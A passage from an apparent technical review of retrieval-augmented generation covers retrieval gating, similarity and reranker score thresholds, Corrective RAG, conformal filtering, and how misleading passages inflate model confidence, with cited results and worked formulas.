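On average, the ideal trigger scores 8.2 points above the better of "never" and "always", and the best gate scores 1.0 point above that baseline, about an eighth of the possible gain. Even an eighth is a generous estimate, because it comes from picking the best of 27 measures after seeing the results. One point is also only five questions per dataset. Some of the remaining gap may also be luck, as with the coding agents.

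The ideal figures also show how often retrieval does harm. On Natural Questions, the ideal trigger is right on 60.8% of questions and "always retrieve" on 49.6%, so retrieval must have spoiled the answers to 11.2% of questions, and it fixed the answers to 16.2%. On TriviaQA, it spoiled 12.6% and fixed 10.0%, so always retrieving did worse there than never retrieving.

On four of the six datasets, the best gate retrieved for at least 96% of the questions, so it hardly differed from always retrieving. Marina and colleagues found that features of the question, such as how many people view the Wikipedia pages of the people or places it mentions, worked about as well as uncertainty without any extra calls to the model. But many of the gates that used these features also retrieved for nearly every question, so matching the accuracy of always retrieving doesn't show that they can identify the questions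 that need retrieval.

A system can also be accurate for reasons other than its retrieval trigger. DRAGIN, a purpose-built system that monitors token probabilities as the model writes, had the highest accuracy on TriviaQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Yet its trigger score barely predicted whether the model could answer correctly without retrieval, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.58. DRAGIN retrieved more than twice per question on average and rewrote its queries as it went, which probably helped accuracy more than when it retrieved.

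Asking a model whether it needs retrieval can fail completely. In one test in *Decide Then Retrieve*, Qwen2.5-7B requested retrieval for 0.1% of questions, although it answered only 22.8% correctly without retrieval and 35.8% when it always retrieved. The larger Qwen2.5-72B requested it for 51.4%. This worked well when the larger model also answered the questions, as it got 38.5% right, compared with 38.8% when it always retrieved. When it decided for the 7B model, accuracy was only 32.0%, because its decisions didn't account for which questions the smaller model couldn't answer without retrieval.

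### Always searching or searching when unsure

*Decide Then Retrieve* gives a simple rule for when a search is worthwhile:

P(finding the right passages) × P(answering correctly from them) > P(answering correctly from memory)

If the retriever succeeds 70% of the time and the model then answers correctly 80% of the time, the left side is 0.56. The system should search whenever the model's chance of answering correctly without searching is below 56%. The rule leaves out the time and expense of searching, and it is too pessimistic in assuming that a model given the wrong passages always answers wrongly. Still, it shows why a gate is most useful when the model can answer many questions without searching and the retriever is unreliable. With a near-perfect retriever, a gate can improve little on always searching.

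To test this, Dong and colleagues compared each confidence gate with the best policy that ignores confidence, either reading the same number of passages for every question or mixing two amounts at random, within the same average limit. When the limit was one passage for every two questions, the gate scored 1.0 to 7.5 points higher in all seven settings. When the limit allowed at least one passage per question, the gain depended on the source of the passages. With the small prepared pools, where passages rarely did harm, the gate gained at most 1.1 points, and reading two or three passages for every question was as good or better. With the Wikipedia index, where passages often did harm, the gate gained about 5 points for Qwen3-8B on trivia questions.

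Those comparisons count passages rather than time, and the gate takes time to get a confidence score because the model must first answer from memory. The break-even rule is the same as for a cascade's small model, with time in place of money. For Qwen3-8B on trivia questions with prepared pools, answering from memory took 107 milliseconds and retrieving and reading one passage took 146, so the gate had to skip at least 73% of the questions to save any time. Across the seven settings, this minimum ranged from 73% to 96%. Compared with policies that took equally long, the gate kept an advantage in only three settings, all with the Wikipedia index, where it skipped most questions. One of those gains, for Qwen3-32B on Natural Questions, nearly disappeared when answers had to match the reference exactly.

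A chatbot with built-in search avoids most of this delay because it can request a search without first writing an answer. Its searches are also cheap. At the $10 per 1,000 searches that Kale used, each extra right answer on old facts cost about three cents in search fees with GPT-5-mini and Haiku, excluding the cost of reading the pages. Searching for the roughly 103 questions on which Haiku didn't search would have added about a dollar. For factual questions like these, where an error matters more than a cent or a short wait, it makes sense to search by default and use labelled questions to check how many right answers become wrong after searching.

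Facts that change need a separate rule, because neither the model's confidence nor its past accuracy shows whether a fact is out of date. All 288 of Kale's fresh questions asked about the present, and many contained words such as "currently". A rule outside the model that forces a search for questions about the present would have triggered the 62 searches that GPT-5-mini and Haiku missed, though the models would still have had to write good queries and choose reliable pages.

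## Similarity scores used to decide whether retrieval has succeeded

A retriever returns its closest matches even when nothing in the collection answers the question, so a system needs a way to tell whether the search worked. Many systems use the retriever's own score. *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) notes that the popular developer toolkits LangChain and LlamaIndex both filter passages with a fixed similarity threshold, much like the `score_threshold` setting in OpenAI's service.

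### Why one threshold doesn't suit every query

The usual score is cosine similarity. For a question embedding q and a passage embedding d, it is

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

where q · d multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, and |q| and |d| are the lengths of the two vectors. For the tiny embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The result measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and nothing in the formula ties it to how often passages with that score are relevant.

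*Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval* (Loghmani, 2026) reports that unrelated texts often have a similarity of 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the embedding model. A score of 0.5 can therefore indicate a good match with one model but be typical of unrelated texts with another.

Even within one model, scores for different queries may not be comparable, because of how developers train retrievers and rerankers. A common choice is the softmax loss. If a query has n passages with scores s₁ to sₙ and the first passage is the relevant one, then

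loss = −ln( exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)) )

If the relevant passage scores 2 and two others score 1 and 0, the softmax fraction for the relevant passage is 0.665 and the loss is 0.41. Adding 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount. As *RD-Suite* (2023) explains, many other ranking losses have this property, since they depend only on differences between scores. Training pushes the relevant passage above the others for the same query, but it doesn't stop a model from scoring everything high for one query and everything low for the next. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, which limits these shifts, but a shift of 0.1 can still move many passages across a threshold.

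A reranker can instead learn from yes-or-no relevance labels, using a loss that converts each score to a probability and compares it with that passage's label. Adding 10 to every score would make irrelevant passages look almost certain to be relevant, which would sharply increase the loss. Training this way gives the scores a fixed scale, but that scale reflects the mix of labels in the training data.

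Suppose one in 16 training passages is relevant, so the odds of relevance are 1 to 15. If a quarter of the passages are relevant when the system is in use, the odds are 1 to 3, five times higher. If relevant and irrelevant passages each look the same as they did in training, a passage that scores 0.17 (odds of 1 to 5) now has an even chance of being relevant, but a gate at 0.5 would discard it.

Developers can combine the yes-or-no loss with the softmax loss, but the two are minimised by different scores. If two passages have an 80% and a 40% chance of being relevant, the yes-or-no loss is lowest when their scores differ by 1.79, and the softmax loss is lowest when they differ by 0.69. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022) describes this conflict and changes the softmax loss so that the same scores minimise both. According to *Explain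 then Rank* (2024), however, such calibrated losses are hard to apply to large neural rerankers, partly because comparing many passages at once takes a lot of memory.

### Two queries with the same top score

Holdcroft and colleagues illustrate the problem with two queries whose best passages both score 0.85. In the failed search, the lower-ranked passages score almost as high. In the successful one, the best passage stands well clear of the rest. With invented scores for the 25th passage, the example looks like this:

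| | Best passage | 25th passage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed search | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Successful search | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

Both searches pass a threshold of 0.8 on the top score, but only the successful one passes a threshold of 0.1 on the gap. The gap also stays the same if all of a query's scores shift by a constant.

Holdcroft and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to what similarity measures. A passage can score highly for being about the right subject even if it violates a condition in the question, such as a date. Many such passages get similar high scores, whereas a passage that satisfies the condition tends to stand out. The shifting scale could also contribute to the failures, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

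They tested 11 retrievers on 28 datasets, counting a search as successful if at least one of the top 25 passages was relevant. This table gives the range of AUROC across the retrievers:

| Type of query | Datasets | Top score | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching by meaning | 4 | 0.58 to 0.75 | 0.63 to 0.81 |
| Reasoning about time | 12 | 0.47 to 0.65 | 0.53 to 0.71 |
| Logical reasoning | 12 | 0.52 to 0.61 | 0.61 to 0.65 |

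On the logical reasoning queries, the 0.61 for the top score came from BM25, an older method that matches words rather than embeddings. No neural retriever did better than 0.57. Four other measures of score spread worked about as well as the gap, so the choice among them matters little.

Counting retrieval as successful when at least one of 25 passages is relevant is lenient. A system that passes only five passages to its answering model may leave out the relevant one, and some questions need several passages. The gap was still generally the better signal when Holdcroft and colleagues counted only the top five.

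They also tested whether the scores predict correct answers. For each of 1,384 reasoning queries, Qwen3.6-27B answered from the top five passages and GPT-4o judged the answer. They then calculated what the accuracy would have been if the system had answered only the queries with the highest scores:

| Queries answered | Chosen by top score | Chosen by score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 65.8% | 74.1% |
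| Top 25% | 65.6% | 71.0% |
| Top 50% | 64.5% | 68.8% |
| All | 63.5% | 63.5% |

Refusing nine out of ten queries based on the top score could raise accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points. Using the gap instead raised it by 10.6 points, but a quarter of the remaining answers were still wrong.

These are averages over 14 retrievers (the text gives 11, but the detailed results list 14), and one of them, Qwen2, affects them strongly. Qwen2's accuracy was 65.8% overall but only 39.1% on the 10% of queries with its highest top scores. When the 10% were chosen by gap instead, its accuracy was 76.8%. Without Qwen2, the gap's average advantage at the 10% level shrinks from 8.3 points to about 6. The gap did worse than the top score for BM25 and RaDeR, slightly for one and clearly for the other. Each retriever's accuracy at this level comes from only about 138 queries, so differences of a few points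 for a single retriever could be chance.

The gap's average AUROC for predicting a correct answer was only 0.573, compared with 0.513 for the top score. Even a perfect measure of retrieval success would probably have an AUROC well below 1 here, because a model can answer correctly from memory when retrieval fails or give a wrong answer when it succeeds. The gap takes almost no computation and is usually better than the top score, but a system that uses it alone to decide when to answer will either give many wrong answers or refuse most questions.

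### Rerankers and the 0.5 cut-off

A reranker reads the question and passage together, so its score should be a better guide to relevance. Many rerankers report a probability of relevance, which makes 0.5 look like a natural threshold. Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer (2026) tested this threshold in *System One Models Are Not Better Rerankers*, using rerankers and decision models, the type Rao and Callison-Burch used as cheap judges. Every system scored the same 100 candidate passages for each query.

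Dinzinger and colleagues measured the quality of the kept passages with F1, which balances precision and recall. They also calculated how much F1 would rise with the best threshold for each collection of queries, chosen in hindsight. The first five models in this table are rerankers and the last two are decision models:

| Model | ECE | Passages kept at 0.5 | F1 at 0.5 | Gain from best threshold |
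|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-Encoder-large | 0.495 | 52.2 | 31.6 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B | 0.511 | 58.4 | 31.8 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.257 | 32.2 | 46.3 | 9.0 |
| Prism-4B | 0.218 | 23.1 | 51.0 | 2.8 |
| The study's own 27B reranker | 0.110 | 7.9 | 48.3 | 5.9 |
| Kev-4B | 0.132 | 21.9 | 42.6 | 1.4 |
| Jev | 0.075 | 16.0 | 54.7 | 1.7 |

Set-Encoder ranked passages well, but its scores were far too high. With the best threshold, its F1 would be 52.7, close to Jev's F1 at a threshold of 0.5. Kev-4B's scores were much better calibrated, and 0.5 was nearly the best threshold for it, but it ranked passages less well, so no threshold would have raised its F1 above about 44.

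The study's own reranker was trained on groups of one relevant passage and 15 irrelevant ones, with both a ranking loss and a yes-or-no loss. It was underconfident and kept only 7.9 of the 100 passages, as expected if relevant passages were more common in the test than in training.

Calibrated scores, unlike a ranking, can be added up to estimate how many relevant passages a search has found. Jev's estimates were off by an average of 6.3 passages per query and Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B's by 24.8. Always guessing a collection's median number of relevant passages was off by 8.6.

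Recalibration didn't fix the 0.5 gate. Dinzinger and colleagues first tried temperature scaling, fitted on queries from MS MARCO, a large search dataset, which reduced the ECE of Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B from 0.511 to 0.326. But temperature scaling divides each raw score by a positive constant, which never changes the score's sign. Since a probability is above 0.5 exactly when the raw score is positive, temperature scaling can't change which passages a 0.5 threshold keeps.

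Platt scaling also shifts the scores, so it can change decisions. It made them much worse, lowering F1 at a threshold of 0.5 to 8.1 or less for every reranker. The MS MARCO queries have about one labelled relevant passage each, but the test queries have many, so the recalibrated probabilities were far too low. Platt scaling raised the ECE of the study's own 9B reranker from 0.111 to 0.231.

Calibration depends on how "relevant" is defined as well as on how often passages are relevant. When asked whether a passage answered the query, Jev had an ECE of 0.075. When the question also accepted information that directly addresses the query, the ECE rose to 0.224, although the ranking hardly changed. The test labels followed the stricter definition. A developer who wants to keep only passages that contain an answer should ask the model whether each passage contains one, and choose the threshold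 with labels that use the same definition.

### Corrective RAG's three score bands

The gates so far keep or drop passages, or refuse to answer. Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built an influential system that can also replace a bad search with a new one. A small language model, the evaluator, scores each of about ten retrieved passages from −1 to 1. On PopQA, the thresholds were 0.59 and −0.99, which divide the searches into three bands:

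- **Correct:** at least one passage scores above 0.59. The system uses the retrieved passages and doesn't search the web.
- **Incorrect:** every passage scores below −0.99. The system discards them all and searches the web.
- **Ambiguous:** anything in between. The system combines the retrieved passages with web results.

The system also splits passages into short strips of text and discards the strips that score badly.

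Yan and colleagues chose different thresholds for different datasets and say only that they set them empirically. The upper threshold was 0.5 for science questions and 0.95 for biographies, so a score of 0.7 could be labelled "correct" for a science question and "ambiguous" for a biography.

Corrective RAG raised accuracy on PopQA from 50.5% to 54.9% with a LLaMA 2 model answering the questions. Adding web results to every question, without the gate or the filtering, reached only 52.2%. But the three bands probably weren't the main reason for the improvement. Removing any one of them lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.7 points across two answering models, while removing the strip filtering lowered it by more than five.

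### A wrong passage graded correct

Yan and colleagues trained the evaluator to treat a passage as a positive example if it came from the Wikipedia article on the question's subject. Such a passage doesn't always contain the answer, so the evaluator is likely to mistake some on-topic passages for ones that do.

Take one of their example questions, "What is the religion of John Gwynn?", and suppose the retriever finds a passage about his career that doesn't mention religion. The evaluator gives it 0.7 because it is about the right person. The error then travels through the system:

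1. The score is above 0.59, so the whole search counts as correct, even if the other nine passages score close to −1.
2. The system skips the web search that might have found the answer.
3. The same evaluator scores the strips of text. Those that name Gwynn are likely to survive for the same reason the passage did.
4. The answering model writes its answer from these strips, and no later gate checks it.

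When one high score is enough for the evaluator to judge retrieval successful, the risk of a false positive also grows with the number of passages. If each of ten irrelevant passages had an independent 3% chance of scoring above the threshold, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. The chances are unlikely to be independent in practice, but each additional passage still gives the evaluator another opportunity for error.

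Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, ran the original evaluator on 1,385 PopQA questions with a different answering model, Phi-3-mini. The main run had no web search, so only the first row of this table shows how the full design would handle its questions:

| Band | Questions | Accuracy | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
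| Correct | 754 | 78.1% | 165 |
| Ambiguous | 379 | 19.3% | 306 |
| Incorrect | 252 | 36.1% | 161 |

The evaluator identified many of the better searches. But a full system would not have run a web search for questions in the "correct" band, so a search could not have corrected the 165 wrong answers there. The gain over ordinary RAG on the whole set was 3.0 points. Yalavarthi describes the 78.1% as a gain of 26.7 points, but that compares accuracy on the questions with the best passages to ordinary RAG's accuracy on all the questions.

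Surprisingly, accuracy was higher when the evaluator rejected every passage (the "incorrect" band) than when its scores were inconclusive. Phi-3-mini could often answer questions about countries and sports from memory, which raised accuracy in the "incorrect" band, but passage scores can't measure that ability.

Religion questions were the worst case. The evaluator placed most of the 40 in the "correct" band, but the system answered only 5% of them correctly. Yalavarthi attributes this to passages that were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer. An analysis of which words affected the score supports this explanation. Names that appeared in both question and passage raised the score most, while a correct passage about who directed *Titanic* scored low. The analysis covered only nine examples, and the accuracy figures come from a single run.

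The thresholds also failed to transfer to science questions. With the PopQA values, 88.3% of questions from the ARC set fell into the "ambiguous" band. In a full system, nearly all of those questions would trigger a web search, so the gate would prevent few searches.

### Predicting whether a passage will lead to a right answer

Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, replaced the relevance score with a prediction of whether someone relying on the passage will answer correctly. Their system, CalibRAG, trains a forecaster for this purpose. To make each training label, one language model writes guidance based on a passage, and a model playing the user answers the question ten times with that guidance. If seven answers are right, the label b is 0.7. The forecaster's prediction f then has the loss

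loss = −[b × ln f + (1 − b) × ln(1 − f)]

which is lowest when f equals b. Unlike the softmax loss, it gives the score an absolute meaning.

For each new question, the forecaster scores 20 retrieved passages and the system uses the highest-scoring one. If that passage scores below 0.5, the system can rewrite the query and search again. This second search requires more computation, but it improved results for every combination of dataset and retriever that Jang and colleagues tested.

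On HotpotQA, CalibRAG had an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.477 and 0.607 for a conventional reranker. The calibration comparison gives CalibRAG an advantage, because a relevance score is not designed to predict correct answers. But CalibRAG also chose more useful passages, raising accuracy from 35.0% to 42.4%.

Its forecasts were less accurate with Llama-2-7B as the answering model. The ECE was 0.258 on Natural Questions and 0.217 on WebQA, so a prediction of 0.5 was still a poor basis for a fixed threshold. An AUROC of 0.725 also means that the forecasts for right and wrong answers overlap substantially. The training labels depend on the answering model and on simulated users, so a developer who changes either may have to generate them again. Jang and colleagues used about 21,000 labelled examples, and every label required several model calls.

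### Guaranteeing that relevant passages survive

Conformal passage selection keeps the existing score and uses labelled passages to choose the threshold, much as Dou and colleagues used labelled questions. Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied it to short snippets of retrieved text in *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*. With 99 labelled relevant snippets and a target of keeping 90% of relevant snippets, the method ranks the 99 from highest to lowest score and sets the threshold at the score of the 90th. If new snippets resemble the labelled ones, a relevant snippet has at least a 90% chance of passing.

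An arbitrary threshold doesn't control the share of relevant snippets that retrieval keeps. On one collection of news questions, a cosine threshold of 0.50 kept an average of 76% of the relevant snippets per query, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Raising the threshold to 0.60 reduced the average to 43%. The conformal thresholds met their targets on average, but with cosine scores the conformal method also applies the same threshold to all queries, so the share kept still varies between queries.

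The guarantee also doesn't limit how many irrelevant snippets pass. Suppose a search returns 100 relevant snippets and 900 irrelevant ones, and the threshold keeps 90 relevant and 600 irrelevant snippets. This would meet a 90% target, but only 13% of the kept snippets are relevant. In the study, filtering had a small effect on answers. Their F1 rose from 0.69 without filtering to 0.72 with a 95% target. With an 80% target it fell to 0.68, which was not significantly different from the unfiltered score. A language model labeled the snippets for relevance and people checked a tenth of the labels, so the guarantee applies to relevance as the model labeled it.

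Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, found a more serious problem when the retriever is weak. They set the threshold using correct passages that had reached the top ten, so their guarantee about how often the filter keeps a correct passage doesn't cover passages the retriever missed. If a retriever finds the right passage for 70% of questions and the filter keeps 90% of those, the right passage reaches the answering model for only 63% of questions. They describe the guarantee as the chance that a passage above the threshold is correct, but their procedure controls the chance that a correct passage is above the threshold.

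The tests covered 13 datasets with a target of 90%. On TAT-QA and FinQA, two sets of financial questions, only 61.4% and 75.8% of questions had any passage above the threshold. Filtering lowered the share of answers that a judge model rated consistent from 65.3% to 49.7% on TAT-QA and from 59.7% to 49.5% on FinQA. On most of the other datasets, filtering helped or made little difference, with gains of up to 6.5 points.

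The share of questions with at least one passage above the threshold largely predicted whether filtering would help, and developers can measure that share without grading any answers. When it is well below the target, as it was on the financial questions, improving the retriever should come before adding a filter.

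## Passages that make a model surer of a wrong answer

A passage can get through every filter in a retrieval pipeline and still lead to a wrong answer. It may contain a false statement, or a true one that answers a slightly different question. The answering model often repeats that statement with high confidence, so a gate that checks confidence in the final answer accepts the wrong answer.

### What the score measures once a passage is in the prompt

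Suppose a pipeline receives the question "When did we go to the moon?" and the model answers "1969" with a confidence score of 0.55. The gate triggers a search because the score is low. The retriever finds a passage about Apollo 17, which landed on the moon in December 1972. The model reads it and answers "1972" with a score of 0.97, and the last gate returns that answer. The search has replaced a right answer with a wrong one and removed the low score that would have warned of a problem.

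Without a passage, the token probability of an answer such as "1969" depends on what the model learned in training. Once a passage names a year, the probability mostly reflects how clearly the passage points to that year. A clear but misleading passage can therefore produce as high a score as a clear and correct one. Sampling more answers doesn't solve this if they all depend on the same passage.

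A small invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the retrieved passage gives the right answer to 70% of questions, and the model repeats the passage's answer with a confidence of 0.97. If the model copies a right answer correctly 97% of the time and a wrong passage always misleads it, its accuracy is

0.70 × 0.97 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.679

The model is right about 68% of the time, 29 percentage points below its confidence. Suppose that before retrieval it had given every answer a confidence of 0.5 and been right half the time. Retrieval would then have raised its accuracy by 18 points, but also raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from zero to 0.29.

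Recalibration could lower the 0.97 to 0.68, but every answer would still have the same score, so the score would still be useless for gating. The system would need other evidence, such as a second source or the answer the model gave before it read the passage.

Real models sometimes answer correctly even when the passage is wrong. If the model in the example did so for a third of its wrong passages, its accuracy would be about 78%.

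### How uncertainty should change

*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) compares a model's answer and uncertainty before and after it reads a passage. The paper proposes five rules, called axioms, for how the uncertainty should change, and tests seven uncertainty scores against them. A high uncertainty score means low confidence.

One of the seven is semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. The calculation has four steps:

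1. Sample several answers to the same question, ten in this study.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
4. Take the logarithm of each group's total, average the logarithms, and reverse the sign.

For K groups with total probabilities P₁ to P_K, this gives

semantic entropy = −(ln P₁ + … + ln P_K) / K

If the answers form two groups with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the result is 1.15. A single group with a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. This version of entropy counts all groups equally, whereas the textbook formula weights each group by its probability.

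The other scores included predictive entropy, which skips the grouping, and three measures of how similar the sampled answers are. Soudani and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on about 3,000 questions each from NQ Open, TriviaQA and PopQA. They used passages from three retrievers and, for comparison, known relevant passages and random irrelevant ones.

This table shows the five rules and the average semantic entropy of Llama 2 on NQ Open, before and after it read a passage:

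| Rule | Answer | Passage | Uncertainty should | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positively consistent | Unchanged | Supports it | Fall | 5.17 → 4.52 |
| Negatively consistent | Unchanged | Contradicts it | Rise | 5.50 → 5.11 |
| Positively changed | Changed | Supports the new answer, contradicts the old | Fall | 5.58 → 4.03 |
| Negatively changed | Changed | Supports the old answer, contradicts the new | Rise | 5.48 → 4.68 |
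| Neutrally consistent | Unchanged | Irrelevant | Stay about the same | 5.25 → 5.47 |

The first four rows use passages from the word-matching retriever BM25, and a language classifier decided whether each passage supported the answer. Semantic entropy fell in all four rows, including the two where it should have risen, although the fall in the "negatively consistent" row was not statistically significant. In the "negatively changed" row, the model switched from an answer the passage supported to one the passage contradicted. Its uncertainty fell by 0.79, compared with 0.65 when the passage supported an unchanged answer.

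The failure didn't occur in every test. When Soudani and colleagues used the datasets' reference answers instead of the classifier, predictive entropy rose, as it should, in the "negatively changed" cases on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy rose slightly, but not significantly.

Irrelevant passages usually lowered average uncertainty too. On PopQA, a random passage reduced Mistral's semantic entropy from 5.66 to 3.73. Another score, which roughly counts the different meanings among the ten answers, fell from 4.18 to 1.08, the same as with a relevant passage. Llama 2's semantic entropy on the same dataset fell from 4.86 to 4.37 across all questions but rose from 3.90 to 4.32 on those where the answer stayed the same. The overall fall must therefore have come from questions where the random passage changed the answer.

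A difference in prompts may explain some of these falls. The prompt with a passage included an instruction to answer in at most ten tokens, which the prompt without a passage lacked. Kim and Kang found that an instruction to answer briefly can change confidence scores a lot by itself, so a fair comparison would use the same instruction with and without a passage.

### A correction that trusts the passage

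Soudani and colleagues also propose a correction that multiplies the uncertainty after retrieval by a factor. The most successful version uses MiniCheck, a model trained to judge whether a document supports a statement:

corrected uncertainty = (1.20 − a) × uncertainty

a = 0.05 × A + 0.05 × B + 0.90 × C

The scores A, B and C each range from 0 to 1. A measures whether the old and new answers agree, B measures whether the passage supports the old answer, and C measures whether it supports the new one. If the passage fully supports an unchanged answer, A is 1 and the correction multiplies the uncertainty by 0.20. In the "negatively changed" case, only B is 1, so the factor is 1.15. That would raise the table's uncertainty of 4.68 to 5.39, still slightly below the 5.48 before retrieval.

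The correction therefore works mostly by making supported answers look much more certain. With Llama 2 and passages from the retriever Contriever, it raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.675 to 0.759 on NQ Open and from 0.638 to 0.725 on PopQA. With Mistral the gains were smaller, and on TriviaQA the AUROC fell slightly. On NQ Open, the correction increased the share of "negatively changed" cases in which Llama 2's uncertainty rose from 36% to 47%, but uncertainty still moved the wrong way in most of them.

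All five rules assume that the passage is correct. If the Apollo 17 passage counts as support for "1972", the correction multiplies the uncertainty of that wrong answer by 0.30. The correction can detect an answer that conflicts with its passage, but it can make a wrong answer look more certain when the passage is misleading.

### Confidence and accuracy can move separately

*Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ozaki, Kato and colleagues, late 2024) shows why the type of passage matters. The study tested nine models on 2,206 multiple-choice medical questions from the MedMCQA dataset. The models answered with no passage, with an explanation supporting the right answer, or with three explanations taken from unrelated questions.

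This table shows average confidence, then accuracy, for four of the models when the passages came after the question. The confidence figures combine the study's separate averages for right and wrong answers.

| Model | No passage | Supporting passage | Three unrelated passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 57%, 52% | 96%, 88% | 83%, 39% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61%, 49% | 82%, 89% | 58%, 41% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63%, 60% | 84%, 93% | 64%, 45% |
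| Llama 2 70B | 40%, 38% | 52%, 76% | 39%, 28% |

The supporting passage raised accuracy by 33 to 40 points. For three of the models, confidence rose less than accuracy, which left them underconfident. Llama 2's calibration error, by a measure similar to ECE, grew from 2 to 24 points. That error would cause a gate to escalate right answers unnecessarily.

Unrelated passages caused the more dangerous error. Accuracy fell for all four models, but confidence hardly changed for the two Qwen models and Llama 2. Phi-3.5's confidence rose by 26 points as its accuracy fell by 12. Ozaki and colleagues concluded that Phi and Qwen could distinguish relevant passages from irrelevant ones, but Phi's average confidence in its wrong answers rose from 0.51 to 0.80 when every passage was unrelated.

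The test is artificial, since a working retriever would rarely return three explanations of unrelated medical questions. Some results also look like prompt failures. Llama 3.1 70B scored 59% without a passage and about 21% with any passage, even one that contained the answer.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a related effect, in which models declined to answer less often when the prompt included retrieved text. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Fewer abstentions are desirable when the text contains the answer, and accuracy did improve overall. But when the text was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggested that the extra text made the models more confident, but they didn't test this explanation.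 Soudani and colleagues later measured uncertainty directly, and their results support the explanation.

Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer. Using this definition, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly classified 93% of 115 human-labelled examples. Refusing every question with insufficient context would be too strict, because the larger models still answered 35% to 62% of those questions correctly, so the researchers trained a simple predictor that combined a sufficiency label with the model's own confidence. When Gemma 27B answered only the HotpotQA questions with the best scores, this method raised its accuracy on them by more than 10%. On MuSiQue, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time, the label didn't help.

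The definition deliberately allows the plausible answer to be wrong, because a system in use has no reference answer to check against. A false passage that clearly answers the question therefore counts as sufficient, and the combined score can't detect that the passage is false.

### Training models to allow for bad passages

In *NOVA* (January 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues separated the effects of contradictory and unhelpful passages. They asked four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to state their confidence after reading retrieved passages. With ordinary retrieval, the average ECE was between 0.41 and 0.58, depending on the model and retriever.

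Two of the models then received one correct passage, either alone or with two bad ones. Calibration worsened most when the bad passages supported a wrong answer, because the models committed to one side while stating about the same confidence as they did with the correct passage alone. When the bad passages were irrelevant, or on topic but without the answer, average confidence rose. Confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, even though the correct passage was still in the prompt.

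To repair this, Liu and colleagues trained the models to ignore irrelevant passages, and to answer from memory if the passages conflict or none of them helps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes contradictory, unhelpful and irrelevant passages for HotpotQA questions.
2. The model reads a set of passages, judges whether each one can answer the question and whether the set points to one answer, then gives its own answer and confidence. It does this several times per question.
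3. A filter removes responses that misjudge the passages or ignore the rules. Among the rest, it keeps the one whose confidence best matches whether the answer was right.
4. The model trains on about 2,000 of these responses.

Averaging the results over the four models and four datasets gives this comparison:

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.405 | 0.662 |
| Prompt that states the rules | 0.350 | 0.638 |
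| Training on answers and confidence only | 0.406 | 0.646 |
| NOVA | 0.296 | 0.730 |

NOVA reduced the ECE by 10.9 points. Stating the rules in the prompt achieved about half of that reduction but made the ranking slightly worse, so it would help a gate much less. Training on the final answers and confidence levels, without the judgments about passages, didn't reduce the average ECE. With passages from Contriever instead of the artificial ones, NOVA reduced the average ECE from 0.49 to 0.30, which is still too high to treat the stated confidence as a probability.

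The training sets that contained a false passage also contained the correct one, so the model could learn to lower its confidence when passages disagreed. When the model is given only a false passage, there is no such disagreement to detect. Answering from memory also works poorly for facts that have changed since training, like those in Kale's questions about the present.

*CalibraRL*, from October 2026, penalises confident errors directly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, first measured LLaMA 3 8B on Natural Questions with documents supplied. Its ECE was 0.318, and many of its wrong answers scored above 0.8. They then trained models by trial and error, with this reward for each answer:

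reward = 2y − 1 − 0.5 × (c − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the confidence c is the average probability of the answer's tokens. A wrong answer scores −1.02 at a confidence of 0.2 and −1.32 at 0.8.

The reward for "I don't know" depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. Abstaining earns about +0.44 if five of six attempts were wrong and −0.44 if five of six were right. Across two models and three datasets, the method reduced average ECE by a relative 30.8%. Reference answers determine the reward, so training penalises a model for confidently copying a wrong passage. But in use, the model has no reference answer and has to recognise a misleading passage from the prompt and its own knowledge.

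### When retrieval improves calibration

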